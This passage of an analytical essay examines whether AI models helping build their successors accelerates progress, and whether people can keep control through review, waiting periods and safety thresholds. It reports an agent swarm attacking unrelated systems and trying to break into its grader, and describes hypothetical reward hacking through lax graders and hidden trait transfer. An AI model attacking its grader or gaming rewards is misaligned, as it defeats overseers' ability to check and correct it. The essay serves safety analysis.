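The first test takes so little compute that an agent could run dozens of versions overnight. Liu and colleagues' entire search, with 63 small models, took only about as much compute as one run of the second test. Agents do so well at small scale because each test takes so little compute, but for the same reason the results prove little. MiniMax's trial of windowed attention looked fine on standard tests but failed on long texts. In the example, the finer blocks might improve retrieval but make it harder for the model to follow an argument over several pages. Only the third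 test would be likely to show this, and a company can run very few of those. Some problems might appear only after reinforcement learning, when the model starts to work as an agent.

AlphaEvolve's kernel could skip almost all of this because it returned the same numbers as the old one, so engineers could put it into a full-sized run without worrying about its effect on the model's reasoning. A change to attention has to go through every stage, and Liu and colleagues' design has been through only the first two. A developer may well have taken a model's idea further in private, but it would have good reasons to keep the details secret.

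Until the last stage, the agent only proposes changes. It may choose its own experiments within the budget and reject other agents' ideas, which gives it some influence over what people consider, but nothing enters the successor until a person approves it. The agent would be making the decision if the company automatically included any change that passed the first three tests in the next model. A company would probably start with changes that are easy to reverse, such as adjusting the learning rate partway through a run, and leave the architecture until last.

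Approval can also become a formality. Suppose the head of pretraining receives forty such proposals a week, each with the agent's summary of tests it chose itself. She can still refuse any of them, so the agent is still only proposing changes. But if she no longer has the time or knowledge to tell a good change from a bad one, her approval adds very little to the agent's judgement.

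## Whether models' help makes their successors arrive faster

Xue's speech describes an accelerating loop, but models can help design their successors without creating one. A model could supply half the ideas for its successor, yet the successor might still arrive no sooner, because good ideas had become harder to find or the team was waiting for chips. By late 2026 several organisations had tried to measure the effect, and their results look contradictory. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. A month later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

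### When a loop accelerates

Economists have a simple equation for how research effort turns into progress, and forecasters have borrowed it for AI software:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c \times E^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software quality, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If $A$ doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. $E$ is research effort, and $c$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 52 per cent faster. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of quality slows progress by 29 per cent unless effort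 grows.

If AI does all the research, making the software twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many equally capable agents. $E$ then rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of quality makes growth 7 per cent faster, so growth is twice as fast after ten doublings. If $\beta$ is 0.75 instead, each doubling makes growth 10 per cent slower. After ten doublings, growth is at about a third of its original rate, even though AI is doing a thousand times as much research.

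Xue argues only that effort will grow. Whether successors arrive faster depends equally on how much harder the next improvement will be to find, and he doesn't consider that.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly past research had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that, once AI can do the research, the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. In a follow-up later that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A ratio above 1 means acceleration, so their central estimate is just on the accelerating side, but the range also includes loops that would quickly slow down. Past data doesn't narrow the range much, because developers added researchers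 and chips at the same time and it is hard to tell which produced the improvements.

The condition also applies only when AI does nearly all the research, which no company says it has achieved. While people still do much of the work, $E$ can't grow as fast as $A$, and help from models may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose agents double a laboratory's effort once and nothing else changes. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, progress immediately becomes 52 per cent faster. It then slows as the easier improvements run out, and returns to its old pace when the software is 2.3 times as good. In the first few months, a company with a temporary speed-up like this would see much the same thing as a company at the start of a lasting loop.

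### Chips and waiting time

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips and time. Eth and Davidson name two such obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and improving an algorithm often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. A thousand agents sharing one cluster could quickly write a thousand proposals, but most would wait in a queue. If every idea needs a fixed number of chip-hours, extra agents don't increase the number of ideas tested once the cluster is full.

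Eth and Davidson reply that there are workarounds. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each improvement also reduces the compute needed to look for the next one. A better model may also choose better experiments. Suppose a team has enough chips for 20 runs a week and one idea in 20 works, so it finds one improvement a week. If a model can reject half of the bad ideas before anyone runs them, the same 20 runs yield about 1.9 improvements. If it also halves the compute that each run needs, the team can do 40 runs on the same chips and find about 3.8.

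Those numbers depend on the model never throwing out a good idea and on small tests giving the right answer. MiniMax's trial of windowed attention gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because it passed the standard tests and failed on long texts. Experiments also tend to grow along with the models. M4 takes nearly seven times as much computation per token as the M2 series, so a test that runs a fixed fraction of the full training now takes about seven times as much computation for the same amount of text. Even if a developer cut the computation its experiments need to a quarter, it could still end up running fewer of the ones that matter.

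The need for compute probably slows the loop in which models help build their successors, but doesn't stop it. The slowdown varies by company, and should be greater for MiniMax, which is short of chips, than for Google.

### An illustration from MiniMax's figure

MiniMax put M2.7's share of its RL team's work at 30 to 50 per cent but gave no speeds, so the following is an illustration and not an estimate. If a model does a share $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people would, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

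$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $s$ at 10, a share of 30 per cent gives a factor of 1.37 and a share of 50 per cent gives 1.82. These factors cover only the researchers' work. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with four days of work and six of waiting for the run to finish. If the model takes over half of the work, people spend two days on the rest, the model spends a fifth of a day, and the run still takes six days. The total is 8.2 days, a factor of 1.22.

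| Share of the researchers' work that the model does | Speed-up of that work | Speed-up of the whole ten-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.56 |

Even a model that did all of the researchers' work instantly could speed up this cycle only by a factor of 1.67. But a model that did half the work and also found a way to train twice as fast would cut the cycle to 5.2 days, a speedup of 1.92 times.

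The waiting matters less to a team that can start other experiments in the meantime. In this example, each experiment would take 2.2 days of work instead of 4, so the team could complete 1.82 times as many, although each result would still arrive only slightly sooner. Running experiments at the same time requires spare chips, which MiniMax says it doesn't have.

### What happened to individual programmers

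In a trial published in July 2025, METR tested whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20 per cent.

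METR (2026) published newer estimates in February. Returning developers from the first trial now needed 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers needed 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero. METR still thought that the tools of late 2025 probably had made developers faster, and that the trial could be missing much of the gain. Developers who depend on agents for a big job have little reason to enter it in a trial that may forbid using agents. METR started changing the design because of this problem, and no later trial seems to have appeared.

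The tools in that trial are now about a year old, and the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues track have grown several times longer since, so the trials are a poor guide to the size of today's effect. They are still a good reason to distrust people's own sense of how much AI helps them.

Counting finished code avoids that problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this would imply under several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

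The reasoning depends on how much other work each piece of code requires. If researchers had spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still required as much of it, they could not have even doubled their output of code. Since output rose eightfold, either each line now takes less thought and discussion, or much of the new code adds little. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader argued for something like the second possibility, saying that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

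### Google's steady line

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) looked at the whole process of AI research, from idea to finished model, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration. It also found that some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

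The 88 per cent measures how often people were involved in changes, not how long they spent on them. If the other 12 per cent of changes took no time at all, and no other changes saved any, the formula above would make coding 1.14 times as fast. The real gain could be much larger, because a person who steers an agent for ten minutes may have saved a day of typing.

A steady index doesn't show that the models weren't helping, either. In the growth model, improvements become harder to find as software gets better, so a laboratory has to keep increasing its effort to hold a constant pace. Google's agents may have supplied part of that increase. Progress might have slowed without them, but Google hasn't published the comparison needed to check.

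About six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind named self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Things may have changed between the two statements, or he may have been counting help that doesn't show up as acceleration. The statements also served different purposes, since the finding of no acceleration supports a safety report's case that the risk is low, while a story about self-improvement appeals to investors.

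### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for Xue's side is METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment.

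The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

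Much of the case for faster progress depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by one jump, from the Claude model called Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. This is true only if the earlier period also includes the models that were unreleased at the time. A company's internal models are usually ahead of its public ones, so adding them only at the end of a trend line would make it steeper.

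The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the *current* acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That is awkward for Xue, who dated the self-recursive threshold in coding to the end of 2025. The timing matches METR's data well, but if METR is right, other factors did much to start the acceleration, at least at Anthropic, and AI's help has mostly kept it going.

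Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

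Anthropic's public wording was more cautious than its private estimate. Its August risk report said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it attracted attention because a doubling of progress due to AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

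Some headlines made the result sound broader than it was. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured how fast test scores rose on tasks with clear answers. Scores could rise twice as fast without new models coming out twice as often, if each model improved more on the last. The gains may also not carry over to open-ended work.

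### How much help a doubling would take

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far faster, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts.

Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half of the growth and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Finding improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster,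 which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times by now. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own productivity gain at about 12 times.

The match with the staff's figure provides only limited support, because the developers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI had helped them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The range also depends on the middle step's assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress. If the share is two thirds, the range falls from 4–9 to about 3–5, and if it is one third, the range rises to 8–27.

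The same arithmetic can be applied to MiniMax's figure. In the illustration above, a model that did half of the researchers' work made their labour 1.82 times as productive. Under Cotra's equal weights, this would make software progress 1.35 times as fast and overall progress about 1.17 times as fast. A gain of that size would be worth having, but nobody could have distinguished it from the effects of the changes in staff, chips and training methods between M3 and M4.

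Cotra then argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. Cotra's own model implies that the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, because each further improvement takes more work. One doubling, measured over one year at one company, can't show whether models are improving fast enough to accelerate progress further.

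### Epoch's index in November

The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers models from all developers, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, up from the previous record of 169. Two days later Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that this beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week, so the jump wasn't limited to one company.

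Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher almost exactly a year later, which is 1.4 times the earlier pace. That equals METR's result for all developers together, but comparing two models gives only a rough estimate. A quarter of the rise came with the last release, and the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

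Epoch AI found that the index had sped up once before, by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and put more resources into reinforcement learning. Hardly anyone would attribute that to AI doing AI research. A new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without models helping to build their successors, and the above-trend scores of November 2026 could have a similar cause.

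The shape of the curve would help to distinguish a single advance, such as reasoning, from a loop of the kind Xue describes. To test whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI fits several kinds of trend to the same scores, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and curves that keep getting steeper. A single advance should produce a bend and then another straight line, while a loop should keep steepening the curve with each generation. One or two scores above the trend fit both patterns, so it will probably take several more releases to tell which is right.

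### Why the results can all be true

The measurements cover different work, places and times. METR's trials timed open-source programmers using tools from 2025. Google assessed its whole research process. METR's November estimate concerns test scores at Anthropic, including those of models only Anthropic can use. The formula for MiniMax's cycle applies to any laboratory that spends much of its time waiting for results, so agents could easily make coding several times faster while speeding up a company's overall progress by a tenth.

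Developers may also differ in how much their models help. Anthropic, for example, could have had better internal agents than Google in the summer of 2026, or used its agents for more of its research. Developers' baselines differ too, and a company that was already progressing quickly in 2025 has a harder standard to beat.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about automated AI research where experts looking at the same facts were split on whether today's use of AI is the beginning of a feedback loop. More figures on how much code AI writes are unlikely to settle the question, because people who expect a loop and people who expect a one-time speedup would both predict that the share will rise.

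AI's help has probably made progress at Anthropic noticeably faster in 2026. This conclusion rests on one partly redacted assessment, but the assessors had unusual access and were open about their doubts. There is no comparable evidence for MiniMax. No one has shown at any company that the speed-up grows from one generation of models to the next, which is the part of Xue's claim that would matter most.

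### What a decisive measurement would look like

A convincing test would compare research with and without a given model's help while holding compute fixed. A developer could randomly assign its research projects to three groups and give each group the same number of chip-hours. One group would use no agents, one would use last year's model and one would use the newest. The researchers would choose the target and the tests in advance, and include some open-ended work for outside experts to judge. MiniMax could run a small version of this test in its RL team with M2.7 and M4.

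The researchers would also have to count the cost of the help. The Decoder describes a METR method that expresses the cost of running the AI, the compute for experiments and people's time as a single sum of money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about 2,500 dollars for each one per cent gain in speed. A developer could use the same measure to see whether an agent finds improvements for less money or just uses more chips. The developer would still need to check results from such a small model at full scale, by building some of the changes into a successor.

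To find out whether there is a loop, the developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation, each time asking for an equal-sized improvement on the best model then available. If the first improvement takes ten weeks with the current model's help, the second eight weeks with its successor's, and the third six, the models are getting better faster than the problems are getting harder. If each improvement takes ten weeks, the help is only making up for the growing difficulty, even if the agents do more of the work each time. At MiniMax's recent pace of a new model every three to six months, three generations would take nine to 18 months.

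## Whether people can keep control of the process, and whether to slow it

When a model helps to build its successor, its faults can end up in the new model. Xue doesn't discuss who would check for them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could improve models faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this research.

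### How faults could pass into a successor

A successor can learn from the training tasks, graders and text that its predecessor wrote. Suppose a model tends to accept any program that passes the tests, even one that just contains the expected answers. If that model writes the graders for its successor's RL, the successor earns rewards for writing such programs and may later write even laxer graders. People who read samples of the tasks can catch this if the fault is visible.

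Some faults can pass from one model to another without being visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. A successor pretrained from scratch is therefore less exposed to this kind of inheritance than a later version of the same model. M4's general model was more exposed, because the 28 specialists that taught it all shared its starting point.

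Agents have also attacked the software that scores them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He writes that a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the grader that was evaluating them, and that Anthropic and others had similar but less severe incidents. Those agents weren't building a successor, but an agent that behaved the same way and had access to a training system could change what the next model gets rewarded for.

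People are supposed to catch harmful changes before approving them, but how well they can do this depends on how well they understand the design. Suppose agents propose 400 changes for a successor, 20 of them harmful, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of the harmful ones. Two still get through, and reviewing each change separately won't reveal what the other 380 do in combination. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

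Some testing can't be rushed. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that more capable models have problems that short tests don't easily reveal, such as those that arise in large groups of agents, on long tasks, or in agents with lasting memory. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for ten days, running a thousand copies for one day won't expose it. A company that replaces its research model every few weeks might retire a model before seeing the fault.

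### The case that people are still in charge

People still make the main decisions. M2.7's researchers kept the critical ones for themselves, and OpenAI's staff choose which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up. Amodei writes that models can't yet build their successors without people. Most of the changes models make today, such as a faster kernel or a new guideline in a scaffold, are also easy to check or undo.

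Models can also do safety research. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, the company's first goal is to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement loop. The argument is that if models double the speed of all research, they also double the speed of finding hidden faults and writing better monitors.

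That works only if safety research speeds up as much as the rest. Researchers can measure pretraining loss easily, but it is harder to measure whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. Agents also do worst on tasks with no clear way to score the results, so they may help least with the hardest parts of alignment. And if the agent doing the safety research has a flawed aim, people need an independent way to check its conclusions.

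Checking also takes compute. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute. MiniMax, which has far fewer chips, would find a similar increase harder to manage.

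People probably control the process today, but they keep that control by using time and chips for checks that competitors could skip. Amodei's proposals are meant to protect the time needed for those checks.

### Amodei's delay and the 14-day wait

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

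According to the second essay, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the run further if necessary.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes his argument that even a short wait prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. People would also get some time to study the model before it contributes to its successor.

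At MiniMax's recent pace of a new model every three to six months, a 60-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for a third to two thirds of that interval. A 14-day wait would take up at most about a sixth.

Anthropic's wait also seems to leave a gap, because it begins only after a model has finished training. OpenAI and MiniMax have both described early versions of a model working on later versions of the same model, which is a tighter loop than a finished model working on its successor. annawang's proposal would cover those early versions. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period, which would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, so the developer would have no reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

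Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. They want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Reece, Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it becomes. A waiting period is much easier to enforce, because an auditor can count days but would struggle to measure how far a model exceeds human understanding.

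财联社's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026) ("OpenAI's CEO explains the reasons for slowing AI") reports that in September Donald Trump called a slowdown unnecessary and a danger to America's lead in AI. Responding to the same concern, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that competitive pressure is no excuse for recklessness and that pacing AI development doesn't mean stopping it.

### How much time these steps would buy

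The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tested Amodei's measures in its model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

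| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay, by contrast, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay stops only one training run. Researchers can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments during those six weeks, and the January run can use whatever they find.

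The waiting periods delay progress more because they recur with every new model, but a 14-day wait sets progress back by less than 14 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. If the new model would make research 25 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old one equals 11.2 days with the new, so the laboratory loses 2.8 days. The loss grows with the size of the improvement from one model to the next, so waiting periods slow the loop more when it is running faster.

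These figures depend on a forecasting model that makes many assumptions about how AI research will speed up, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the 60-to-90-day wait is high. But the ranking is believable, because a rule that applies to every generation should slow a feedback loop more than one late start.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the two-to-three-day estimate, though Amodei's essay contains a partial reply. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he instead measures the delay against the competition, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter there adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another asks whether the company had just finished a pretraining run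 and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

Amodei measures what Anthropic may lose by delaying, and Lifland measures how much later the danger arrives, but neither measures what the company gets done in the six weeks. If better security stops someone from stealing the weights, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and they could find out whether the company spent the time on security and alignment.

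Other critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes there might be six more generations of Claude before the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the time lost would be less because research continues with older models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small.

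Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects learning to align superintelligent AI to take many years, longer than America's lead over China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. He also favors a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would limit experiments whether people or models thought of them.

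### What triggers the developers' own rules

The three leading developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds for how well a model can do AI research, or how much it speeds that research up. The frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Developer | What triggers the threshold | What must follow |
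|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025 version) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025 version) | Fully automated AI research, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
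| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025 version) | Models have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Better protection of weights, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025 version) | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same review, with tighter protection of weights |
| Anthropic (2026 version) | AI doubles the pace of progress | A case in the company's risk report that it is controlling the danger |

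Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the wording may have changed, but the company still uses the levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High when it launched on 17 November, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. Under the 2025 wording, a model can reach High by being a very good assistant, without proposing any design of its own.

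If self-improvement contributed as much to recent gains as the head of Google DeepMind said in November, Google should explain why that contribution doesn't count as a substantial acceleration under its threshold, or say that it now does.

Anthropic's threshold depends on a number that METR could estimate only roughly, with plausible values above and below two. Crossing the threshold also doesn't automatically stop training. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The six-week delay was therefore a voluntary decision by the company's leaders.

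These thresholds are based on how much a model helps, so a model could cross several of them by doing an enormous amount of routine work without having one original idea. Xue's prediction could also come true without a model crossing any of them, if researchers adopted a model's design idea but progress became no faster. The lower thresholds don't depend on whether a person approves the result.

### China's framework and what MiniMax has promised

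In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework lists uncontrolled AI research as one of the risks it covers and sets two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning, after which a developer should add safeguards and restrict how people can use the model. At a red line the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

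The framework considers a model's ability, the environment in which it runs, and the source of the threat, such as a malicious user or the model itself. This suits research agents well, because the same model is more dangerous when it has many chips and write access to the training code than when it runs in a chat window.

No model crossed the yellow line for AI research in the tests the laboratory published alongside the framework, but today's models are far more capable. In its February 2026 follow-up, the laboratory studied "mis-evolution", where an agent's behaviour gets worse as it expands its own memory and set of tools. M2.7 has a very similar set-up, with permanent memory and skills it writes itself.

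The framework is voluntary and doesn't bind MiniMax. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024, promising among other things to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Those commitments don't include a threshold for AI research.

MiniMax made a more demanding promise when it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies had first announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep the risk below that point.

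MiniMax doesn't appear to have published a framework for when it would slow or stop this work. It has mentioned safety guardrails in M2.7's scaffold and human review of critical decisions, but it hasn't defined a level of research ability that would make it stop, or promised to wait before letting a new model work on the next one. The company may have internal rules, but outsiders can't tell what would make it slow down. It said in March that its goal was development without human involvement.

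### The 2024 Beijing statement

Chinese and Western scientists had tried to rule out part of that goal in March 2024, when a group including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They specified that this includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers successors.

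Xue's prediction is compatible with the statement if he meant that models will carry out work or propose designs, as long as people approve the changes and help make them. If he meant that models will adopt changes to a successor on their own, he was predicting something the signatories wanted to prevent.

It is harder to say whether M2.7's loop of a hundred rounds had "explicit human approval". People approved the experiment, but the model chose and kept each change by itself. The answer depends on whether someone can approve a whole class of changes in advance, and a company could define that class so broadly that it covered nearly everything. Advance approval seems harmless for a scaffold that anyone can restore in a minute, but it would be a poor rule for a successor's training data or rewards.

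The signatories' limit also applies to what a system is *able* to do, which makes it stricter than a limit on what a company lets it do. A model that could build its successor alone would cross the line even if its developer insisted on approving every step. So developers aiming for a fully automated researcher are working towards an ability the statement rules out, however carefully they intend to use it.

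The statement has no legal force. Governments have since taken some smaller steps, and in his second essay, Amodei welcomes a White House plan for a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents. A hotline might help them respond after something goes wrong, but it doesn't commit either country to human approval.

### What open weights change

A company can impose a waiting period on a model that runs only on its own machines. But once MiniMax has published a model's weights, anybody with enough chips can remove its guardrails and run it in a loop without review. The company can't recall the weights if it later finds a fault. A two-week wait before internal use would do little good if the company had already released the model publicly.

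The cost of such a loop depends on which part of development it covers. To attempt the kind of post-training that *PostTrainBench* measures, an agent needs one high-end chip for ten hours. At two dollars an hour, that costs about 20 dollars, plus the cost of running the agent. Pretraining is much more expensive. Training a model with M2's 9.8 billion active weights on 29.2 trillion tokens would take about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 1.2 million chip-hours, or around 2.4 million dollars. Data, staff and failed experiments would add a lot to this, but many companies and some criminal groups could afford it.

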